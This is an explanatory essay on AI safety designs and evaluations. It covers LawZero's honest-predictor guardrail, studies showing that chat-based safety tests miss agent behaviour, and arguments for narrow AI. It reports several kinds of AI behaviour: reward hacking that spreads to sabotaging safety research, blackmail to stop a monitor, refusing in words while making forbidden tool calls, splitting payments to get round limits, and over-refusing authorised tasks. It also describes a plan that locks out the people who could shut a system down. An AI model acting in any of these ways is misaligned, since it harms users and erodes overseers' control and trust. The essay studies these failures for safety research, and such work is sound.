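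One of their examples is a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the chance that the next step goes right, and this forecast affects the step: forecasting 70% makes the real chance 70%, within limits of 25% and 75%. A predictor that wanted the marker at +5 could therefore push it there by forecasting "right" whenever the marker was below 5. But left and right are mirror images here, so invariance requires

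Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the marker's position. At z = 0 the only forecast that satisfies this is 50%, so the predictor cannot push the marker from 0 towards +5.

The protection has gaps because the rule excludes a goal only if some symmetry turns it into a different goal. A predictor that pushed the marker back towards 0 from both sides would still satisfy the equation, because that goal is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues have not analysed how many real goals the rule excludes.

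### Predicting harm without preferring an outcome

The last part is the guardrail, ordinary code that uses the predictor to decide whether to release an answer or allow an action. People first define a harmful event H and choose a threshold α. The guardrail gets the predictor's probability of H if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't, then converts both to log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). It blocks the action if the log-odds of H are higher with the action by at least α.

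Suppose an agent at a clinic wants to delete a folder of old backups, and H is the permanent loss of patient records. The predictor puts the chance of H at 1% if the agent does nothing and 4% if it deletes the folder. The increase is

logit(0.04) − logit(0.01) = −3.18 + 4.60 = 1.42

With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the command. If the agent instead proposes compressing the folder, and the predictor estimates the risk at 1.5%, the increase is 0.41, so the guardrail allows the command.

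The guardrail would block any command whose estimated risk was about 2.7% or higher, so a predictor with a stake in the outcome could get its way by shading its estimates. Whether it learns to do so depends on how its trainers score it. A common score for accuracy is the logarithmic loss, whose average value for a reported probability q is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) when the evidence supports p. The loss is lowest at q = p. Other training signals would teach the predictor to report something else:

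| Training signal | Report when the evidence supports 4% | Report when it supports 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 4% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, with cases of harm counted twice | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Reward whenever a command runs | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |
| Penalty whenever the clinic loses records | over 2.7% | over 2.7% |

The last signal would teach the predictor to exaggerate small risks until the guardrail blocked every command that carried any risk. LawZero's rule therefore forbids rewards for good consequences as well as bad ones. The complete system still favours keeping the records safe, but that preference comes from H and α, which people chose and can change.

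The guardrail has limits even with a perfect predictor. Its design is based on the assumption that blocking an action is safe, which may be false in an emergency. Small risks can also add up. If ten commands each raised the log-odds of losing the records by 0.41, the chance would go from 1% to about 38%, even though the guardrail had allowed each command. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the total risk from all permitted actions stays acceptable. An agent that understood more than the predictor might also disguise what an action was for, so the 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

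### The safety bound

No real predictor will match the Bayesian ideal exactly, and the main theorem concerns the chance that training produces an imperfect one that is also dangerous. A dangerous predictor is one that, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

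All possible predictors can be grouped by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

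The proof is short, but it is hard to show that both numbers are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which could do severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

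The paper gives that figure only to convey scale, since the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. The argument seems weakest here, because in practice the errors could easily have one cause. A predictor that failed to recognise gradual manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies, and a random flaw of that kind would be far more common than 10,000 separate coincidences. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if harmful errors coincide with ways in which a network's answers can vary widely with little increase in training loss.

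The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariant training, which does not reward the predictor for what its answers cause. Such training does not directly select for dangerous predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but finding none would not prove the claim.

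The theorem covers goals that arise inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, errors from too little data or computation, groups of interacting predictors, or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth, so even a perfect predictor could miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

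Bengio and colleagues described the conversion themselves in 2025. A user could put Scientist AI in a loop like the seven-line program and keep asking what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, given the results so far. Since the predictor returns probabilities instead of commands, another program has to generate commands for it to rate. Rating 50 commands at each step of a 100-step task would take 5,000 questions and no training.

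The user might not even need another model to make the suggestions. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions from their predictor by asking how likely each possible next word is. They present this as evidence that the design loses no capability. It also means that someone with unrestricted access could recover a system that writes like people, including people with goals.

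The abstract of the 2026 paper states that the guarantees do not rule out using the predictor in an agentic system. In such a system, they should still preserve the honesty of one component, the predictor. It would have no agenda of its own against the user, and anyone who could read the scaffold could see the system's goal. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in its weights, but it does not protect people from a user who wants to harm them.

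A harmless goal could also lead to a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues worried that asking for plans with a high chance of success might have much the same effect as rewarding success. For instance, the plan most likely to keep a server running might include locking out the people who could turn it off. An honest predictor would correctly give that plan a high chance of success, and the guardrail would have to reject it.

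*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the conclusion as "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This may hold for hidden goals, since an honest predictor is both more accurate and less likely to deceive. But someone could still turn the predictor into an agent, and a more accurate predictor, like a better chat model, would make a more effective agent with little extra work. The predictor adds little to this danger if equally capable agents already exist, but it adds more if LawZero succeeds in making something that understands the world better than any agent does.

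Fornasiere and colleagues suggest controlling access through a public version that accepts only factual questions and refuses to predict what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a certain drug. A second copy of Scientist AI would screen the remaining questions for likely harm. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international treaties. They also expected companies to build dangerous agents anyway, and thought the world would then be better off with an honest system to check them.

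Like the approval step in an agent's loop, the guardrail constrains only those who run it. Someone who obtained the weights could also train the predictor on the results of its actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such training, which would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals.

### The chess objection

Critics of the 2025 proposal thought it distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. For example, someone could train a classifier on records of old chess games to estimate how likely each move is to lead to a win. By the proposal's definition, the classifier has no preference for winning. But if its owner connects it to a board and always plays the highest-rated move, the result is a chess player, even though the weights haven't changed.

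LawZero can accept all of this. It describes agency as a matter of degree, and the 2026 paper notes that a system may be agentic even if the predictor inside it is not. But the classifier and a program trained to win respond differently when the owner changes how their outputs are used. Suppose the owner starts playing the lowest-rated move each time. The classifier's ratings stay the same, because they depend only on the old games, and it loses. A program that continued to receive rewards for winning would learn to give its best moves the lowest ratings.

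An agent in this sense adapts its outputs to what people do with them, including when they are trying to stop it. LawZero's training aims to remove that adaptation, so the boundary is a real one even though relabelling a system is easy. In a board game, the boundary protects the program's owner from being manipulated by it, but it doesn't protect the opponent, who sees much the same play from either program as long as the owner plays the highest-rated move.

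The distinction also depends on where the classifier's data come from. If the classifier learned from the results of its own games, as many chess programs do, its training would reward consequences. Critics also suggested that learning without such feedback might take much more computation to reach the same ability, and that the extra computation might make hidden goals more likely. The 2026 paper reports no experiments that could settle this.

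### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Another objection is that a predictor will be less accurate if it ignores the effects of its own answers. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing unless regulators step in, which would cut the chance to 10%. They will step in if a forecast puts the chance at 50% or more. A predictor that assumes nobody will read its answer will forecast 90%. The regulators will then act, making the true chance 10%.

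The 2025 proposal was open to this criticism because it suggested asking questions as if someone would delete the answer before it could affect anything. Fornasiere and colleagues changed the question to "if you were to answer q, how likely would the event be?" and asked it for different values of q. The predictor can then take its influence into account without getting a reward for using it. They added that ensuring accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

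The 2026 paper turns this into an equation. A forecast q of an event y is consistent if

q = Q(y | the system publishes q)

No forecast for the bank above is consistent, because a forecast below 50% leads to a 90% chance of failure and a forecast of 50% or more leads to a 10% chance. The scaffold can either publish the closest forecast, 50%, which is still 40 percentage points off, or withhold the forecast.

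Other cases have more than one consistent forecast. If a bank's customers stay calm when they read a low forecast of failure but rush to withdraw their money when they read a high one, forecasts of 2% and 90% might both be accurate. A system that could choose freely between them would be choosing whether the bank survives. In LawZero's design, the scaffold makes this choice by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. In theory, this answers most of the objection, and it lets people inspect how the choice is made. The predictor would still have to learn how people respond to its answers before it had given many. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the training data to help with this.

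A related doubt is whether a system that never acts can do good science. Observations alone often cannot separate cause from coincidence, so scientists run experiments. In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would suggest experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories, people would run them, and the results would be added to its data. Until then, it would keep the competing theories and average their predictions. This keeps people in control of the experiments, but it is open to Gwern's objection that competitors who remove the human step will move faster.

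### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that the governments of Canada and Germany had given it a further 300 million Canadian dollars by September 2026. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had also donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

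The published case was still almost entirely theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for turning raw text into attributed records but gives no complete method, and it leaves tests of the main assumptions to future work. One proposed test would check whether the predictor answers consistently when a question is rephrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "someone claimed x". In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. In November, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as something researchers were building.

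In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to start with a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, because training a predictor from scratch would take longer. The 2026 argument assumes a predictor trained from scratch, since an existing language model may already have learned human drives. The safety bound would therefore not apply to a fine-tuned guardrail, though the guardrail could still be useful and its performance would provide some evidence about the design.

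## Safety tests of a chat model and its behaviour as an agent

Besides adding guardrails, developers try to make the model itself safe by training it to refuse harmful requests. They then test the model, mostly by asking it questions and reading its answers. Customers then use the same model inside agents that send emails, change files and move money. The boundary here is between the model the developer tested and the system people use.

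Developers have practical reasons to test the bare model. Questions are easy to ask and score, and every model can answer the same ones. A developer also can't know which scaffolds its customers will write. Leading companies use scaffolds when they test for dangerous abilities, but the scores for bias or truthfulness in a model card, the report a developer publishes with a model, usually come from the bare model.

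### Scaffold-generalization

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examined tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model to judge an action or choose one. In one such test, a babysitter can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something deadly. A good score supports a claim about agents only if the model's answers generalise to its behaviour in real situations once it has a scaffold. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization, and they give four reasons to doubt it:

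- **Inputs.** A questionnaire states the facts that matter, while an agent has to find them in a mass of other material.
- **Outputs.** The model picks from a few options, while an agent builds its own plan out of many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** The model answers once, while an agent acts, sees the result and adapts.
- **Internal processing.** A scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory, so the model reasons differently.

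The main example is a model that is due to be replaced. The questionnaire states this plainly, points out that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent in the same position would see a workspace containing lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nothing in the workspace would mention copying or present the situation as a moral choice.

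Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary. They argue that nobody would bother to build scaffolds if agents behaved just like bare models. Scaffolds do improve a model's ability, but they could do so without making it any more willing to do harm. The paper's stronger evidence is that models often change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, so one answer is poor evidence of how a model will answer the same question in other words, let alone how it will act as an agent.

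They make the same argument about training. Most safety training rewards the better of two short replies to a short prompt, and developers hope the good behaviour will carry over when the model acts as an agent. A developer could train the model inside a scaffold instead, but customers will use other scaffolds.

### The same questions with and without a scaffold

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested part of this assumption directly. He gave six leading models the same questions with and without a scaffold, using four sets of test questions, or benchmarks:

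- BBQ, which tests for social bias
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions
- a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful
- a sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether a model adopts the opinion of the person asking

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct runs the model in a loop like the seven-line program, and the model writes out its reasoning before each action. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. Map-reduce splits a question into smaller ones, sends each to a separate "worker" call and combines the answers in a final call.

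Gringras scored 60,112 responses. He had registered his hypotheses in advance and decided to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if it changed the overall share of safe answers by less than 2 percentage points. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered that share by 0.8 points, from 75.9% to about 75%, so both counted as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

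"Unsafe" here also covers wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and refusals of harmless requests. The largest part of the map-reduce drop came from TruthfulQA, where the share of correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark are multiple-choice tests, and map-reduce handles such questions badly. Suppose a passage mentions that two neighbours, aged 80 and 25, both phoned a repair shop, and the question is which of them had forgotten a password. The options are the older neighbour, the younger one and "not enough information". The correct answer is the last. The scaffold might turn this into two smaller questions:

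1. What does the passage tell us about each neighbour?
2. Which neighbour is more likely to have forgotten a password?

The worker that gets the second question is never given the option "not enough information". It may well guess the older neighbour, and the final call, which does include the options, may then choose the answer that matches the guess. In the actual experiment, DeepSeek V3.2's share of biased answers on BBQ questions of this kind rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

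Gringras confirmed the loss by recording what each call received. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 questions that the scaffold split up, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that went to workers. He then ran a version that added the options to every worker's prompt, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
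| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers (about 60%). Much of the drop therefore came from the scaffold damaging the test question and does not show that the models had become more biased or less truthful. The remaining 40% is harder to explain. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of restoring them.

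A further experiment tested the effect of question format by having five models answer 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. Without answer options, they scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These gaps are far larger than the effect of ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold. However, part of each gap may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the free ones.

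The scoring method can also reverse a result. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests fell 14.2 points under scaffolding when scored by keyword count, but rose 3.6 points when an AI model judged the same responses.

The damage from map-reduce could still matter outside a test. Few people give an agent lettered options, but they do set limits such as "don't contact the client yet", and a scaffold that rewrites requests could lose these in the same way. In Gringras's version, the standing instructions in the system prompt reached every worker, but part of the user's message was lost.

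### Averages that hide opposite changes

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce raised the average share of independent answers by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that predicted either model's share from the average change would have been wrong by more than 15 points.

Gringras found a possible reason in the smaller questions the models wrote for their workers. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of its sets of questions, and Llama 4 did so in about a quarter. Answers were more sycophantic when these details appeared. He looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

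The multi-agent scaffold also had larger effects on some tests than its small average effect suggests. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. The critic was prompted to look for bias, which may have made the models too reluctant to name anyone.

One limit of the experiment is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Without Opus, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points. Another limit is that his scaffolds were simple. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, scores fell 28 points with his map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a LangChain version, whose workers see the original question. "Map-reduce" is therefore too broad a category to have a single effect on safety.

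### Good behaviour in chat and cheating at work

Gringras's models answered questions in every condition. Even the ReAct scaffold gave them only a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the prompt, so no model had the means to do harm, and the results don't show what happens when a model can act.

In an Anthropic experiment published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks in which a model could earn the reward by fooling the tests instead of solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. The researchers then applied standard safety training, based on ratings of chat replies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that the resulting model behaved well in chat tests but still behaved badly in agentic tasks. Chat tests alone would therefore have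 made the training look successful.

This experiment is the most direct evidence against assuming that chat training carries over to agent behaviour, but the case was artificial because the researchers had made cheating easy to discover and were studying a model they already knew was misaligned. The experiment shows that chat training can hide a problem without removing it, but it does not measure how many released models have such a problem.

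Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the first half of the result. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and nearly every attempt ended in cheating. The cheating models did worse on tests of misbehaviour, including one where they could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such change. Jose and Stastny did not add chat training afterwards, so they did not check whether it would hide the damage.

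They found another gap between words and behaviour. Before the coding tasks, they trained some copies on documents explaining that this sort of cheating was compatible with being a well-behaved AI. Those copies endorsed this view when asked and defended it in debate. The researchers hoped that if a model treated cheating as harmless, learning to cheat would not lead it to misbehave elsewhere. Yet after learning to cheat, these copies scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for copies that had not seen the documents.

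The results of a study on a smaller model are closer to the split that Anthropic found. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a written constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. The training reduced cheating on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", but not on a set of software tasks with impossible tests. In simulated office work, the trained models took harmful actions as often as the original model or somewhat more often.

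The researchers then rewarded cheating in coding environments. On one coding test, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to cheat too. These models still cheated less than the original on the short writing tasks, so a tester who used only those tasks would have thought the constitution still worked.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

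A model that nobody has taught to cheat may also behave differently once it has tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open-weight models identical requests with and without a money-transfer tool. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. In one case, the request was to send $2,000 as an "internal correction". The model replied that this was over the limit when it had no tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had one.

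When requests were ambiguous in this way, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules 85% of the time, and Mistral 7B 76%. Without tools, Llama never recommended breaking the rules, and Mistral recommended it for at most 18% of requests of any one type. The study's design explains part of this difference, because a model with no transfer tool cannot exceed the limit. The study also covers only one task and two fairly old models.

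In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave five open-weight models a chat version and a tool version of each request. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The tool versions often named the tool to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. Command R 7B had the best result, but it made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

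Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the model stopped using tools rather than using them more safely.

The same problem appears in models at or near the frontier in early 2026. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them in 17,420 runs, most of which used tricks meant to get past a model's refusals. Models sometimes refused in words and made the forbidden tool call in the same run, as GPT-5.2 did in 21% of its runs under a neutral system prompt. This is sometimes less contradictory than it sounds, because the paper scored the final message, and a model might have looked at private records before declining to pass them on.

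The system prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden call in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% when the prompt told it to check that actions were authorised, and 16% when the prompt encouraged tool use. Whoever writes the scaffold usually writes this prompt, so two companies could get very different behaviour from the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best under the neutral prompt, at 80%, but largely because it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs.

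### Agents that refuse too much

Newer models can have the opposite fault. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on matched sets of tasks that use the same tools and similar steps. In each set, one task looks routine but requires an action the agent has no permission to take, and another looks risky but is fully authorised. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden action in 99.5% of the routine-looking tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4%.

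These models clearly remained cautious when used as agents. The test differs too much from the earlier ones to show that models have improved, but it rules out the claim that safety training never carries over to tool use. *AGENTBOUNDARY* also shows why a safety score means little without a measure of useful work. SmolLM3, a very small model, avoided the forbidden action 78.7% of the time but completed under 5% of the authorised tasks, which suggests that it was often safe only because it was not very capable.

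Changing the scaffold had mixed effects. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same in OpenAI's Codex as in the researchers' basic set-up. In OpenClaw, a scaffold that pushes the model to keep using tools until the job is done, it was just as safe and completed 8 percentage points more of the authorised work. In DeepSeek's own scaffold, DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety score rose from 83.6% to 94.3%, but the model completed 10 percentage points less of the authorised work.

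These studies don't conflict with Gringras's finding that two scaffolds made little difference on average. He kept the task the same and changed the software around it, whereas the tool studies changed the task from giving an answer to taking an action. Bias and sycophancy scores may change little under a simple scaffold, but they don't measure whether a model would transfer money without permission. The evidence against relying on chat results is stronger for claims about actions like this, although much of it comes from small models, simulated tools and requests designed to cause trouble.

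### Testing the system that people will use

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of refusal training can solve this problem. Deleting a file is harmless or disastrous depending on what the user has authorised, and the text the model sees may not include that information. The paper therefore favours outside permission checks like those coding agents already use. Cartagena and Teixeira's results give this some support. Blocking forbidden calls didn't stop the models from attempting them, but it reduced leaks of private data by 6 to 31 points. But *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* goes too far in treating permission as something a model cannot learn to judge. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, the evidence about permission appears while the agent works. Adding a small module that made agents reconsider this evidence before acting improved authorised work by 18 points on average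 without making the agents less safe overall.

To support a claim about an agent, a test has to give it real tools, or convincing copies, and an opportunity to do harm that nobody points out to it. The test should use the scaffold, system prompt and permissions that customers will have. The testers should count attempts as well as completed actions, because a blocked attempt still shows what the agent would have done. They should also include authorised tasks that look risky, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. If the scaffold divides up the work, they need to check that the user's limits apply to every part.

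Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also propose checking the test itself by training a model to have a known fault, such as a tendency to sabotage code, and seeing whether the test catches it in several scaffolds and situations. If the test misses the fault, its results cannot support a claim that other models lack it. A test that passes this check may still miss the fault in a capable model, which might recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

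Even a good result applies only to the combination of model, scaffold, prompt and tools that the testers used. A company that controls its whole product can repeat the test whenever it changes one of these parts, but a developer cannot do this if its customers write their own scaffolds.

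## Narrow AI as the safe alternative to general AI

A developer cannot test a general model in every use its customers will find for it. A system with a single task is easier to test, so several people have proposed building narrow systems instead of general ones, or exempting narrow systems from restrictions on other AI. They use "narrow" to mean different things: a system limited to one subject, a system with broad knowledge but one task, or, as in many of today's products, a general model instructed to stick to one task. An owner can change an instruction in seconds, but a chess program built without any language data would have to be almost completely rebuilt before it could write a sentence.

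### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for bounded systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. He expected "comprehensive AI services" instead, a large collection of systems that each do a particular kind of work for a client and together cover everything a general intelligence could do. His argument has four steps:

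1. People want a general AI because it could do any task, including new ones.
2. Developing a new AI system is itself a set of tasks, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design and testing the result. Specialised systems can do more and more of them.
3. A collection that includes the service of developing new services can therefore grow to cover any task, although no single system in it can do everything.
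4. Anyone with access to this collection would gain little from a general agent that rewrites itself, which would be harder to build and more dangerous.

Drexler thought services would be easier to control for three reasons. A finished service doesn't need to learn while it works, so developers can test the same version that customers will use. Training that rewards good results and penalises wasted computation creates no incentive for work outside the task. Systems from different developers can also criticise each other's work, and Drexler thought people could make it hard for them to collude.

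Drexler's main example was translation. A good translator needs to know some chemistry, history and psychology, so training on very broad text should help. But the job is only to turn one text into another, and it ends when that is done. Drexler concluded that a translation system could have superhuman knowledge of the world without making any plans about it. His proposal limited the system's task and resources but deliberately left its knowledge unlimited.

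He also accepted that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A collection of services that can develop any AI system can develop a dangerous one, and he expected someone to build general agents unless others prevented it. Services working together might also behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He hoped that powerful services would come first and help people control the agents that followed.

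Critics thought Drexler would have to give up either safety or usefulness, because more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Some work is also hard to divide among services. For example, a person writing an essay about a complicated theory keeps an overall impression of the theory in mind throughout, and it is unclear how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing.

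A new project also needs a coordinator to divide up the work, assign the parts and monitor the results. To do this well for long projects, the coordinator would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, which would make it much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. One reply was that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services, but that only helps if they perform about as well together as a single coordinator would. Critics also doubted that demand for general agents would be small. Someone who wants to make money has no particular service to order and may prefer an agent that looks for opportunities by itself.

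### General models took over the narrow jobs

Drexler's report appeared shortly before OpenAI released GPT-2 and contains little about what are now called foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, uses invented costs to illustrate their effect. If training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, a thousand tasks cost $1,000 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all thousand together cost about $2 trillion.

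The same saving makes it cheaper to move from one task to another. Moving from translation to legal work costs another $1 trillion under the first set of prices, but only $1 billion under the second. In the second case, the underlying general model may already do legal work tolerably well without adaptation.

Translation shows how far practice has moved from Drexler's picture. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Other developers then trained transformers on all kinds of text, and many people now ask a general chatbot to translate a letter. A company can sell the same chatbot as a translation service by adding an instruction to translate whatever the user types, and that instruction may be all that keeps the service narrow.

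The essay predicts some specialisation. General models cost more to run, so a company with many documents to translate has a reason to fine-tune a model and then compress it. If compression removed the unused abilities, the result would be closer to what Drexler had in mind. But companies compress models to save money, and they don't have to check which other abilities remain.

Sharing a base model also weakens the checks Drexler relied on, because a flaw in that model can reach every system adapted from it, including those that act as critics. In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one participant argued that copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, so they resembled one big agent more than an economy of separate services. The reply was that copies of GPT-4 did not pursue long-term goals together and that the model was still "just a bounded service".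 That was a fair description in 2023, but it depended on how people were using the model, and the loop that turns a model into an agent already existed.

Drexler was right about much of the structure of AI systems. In Import AI, Clark credited him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services. In his later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that systems with many components have become dominant. In a modern coding product, for example, one call to a model may plan the work while others search files, write code and review it, each with its own instructions and permissions.

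However, these components are often copies of one general model, so the scaffold creates the divisions between them. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he acknowledged in 2023 that language models had made general agents easier to achieve than he had thought. He still believes that a good structure can make a system trustworthy even if some of its parts are unreliable, much as a well-run organisation does not depend on every employee's honesty. This may well work for those who adopt the structure, but it does not stop someone else from giving the same model one open-ended goal.

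### Exempting narrow systems from limits on general AI

Drexler was mostly forecasting what developers would find useful, but later proposals turned the distinction into a rule about what developers should be allowed to build.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger comes from combining strong autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He opposes building systems that do this. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is extremely good at its task but is neither autonomous nor general. Aguirre would still allow systems like these, under rules that become stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three properties. He would also cap the computation used to train and run AI.

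Aguirre's scheme accounts for extension by moving a system that gains a property into a stricter class, but the change is hard to notice. A capable chat model already has two of the properties, and its user can supply much of the third by deleting the line that asks for approval. The cap on computation works even if nobody notices the change, but it does not prevent the conversion of any model below the cap.

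Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses "tool AI" for systems that people can be sure of controlling. His examples include a system that explains how to cure cancer and a self-driving car, so his tools may act on their own. A narrow purpose makes control easier to demonstrate, but a system is acceptable only if that control has been demonstrated. If a buyer later extended the system, the original demonstration would no longer cover it, and the definition alone does not specify who would have to provide a new one.

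A draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would stop large training runs to prevent superintelligence, but its oversight body could make exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A model's field is a weak guide to what it can do, since a model trained to advise doctors may need to read papers, write software and plan experiments. The draft separately limits large amounts of later training, but this limit would not cover extending a model with a scaffold, which involves no training.

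Microsoft has used the distinction between narrow and general AI to describe its own plans. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced in November 2025 that the company would work towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people, operate within limits and tend to specialise in a domain. In medicine, one of the first domains, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO had solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for practising doctors.

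But MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which a general language model plays a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and question each other. It achieved its best result with OpenAI's o3. Removing the medical instructions would leave o3 with all its other abilities. In his announcement, Suleyman described domain-specific systems as an aim but gave no test for when a system stops being domain-specific.

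### How European law tests for generality

The European Union's AI Act had to draw this line in a form that companies could apply. It puts duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition is too vague for a company to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model is probably general-purpose if both of these are true:

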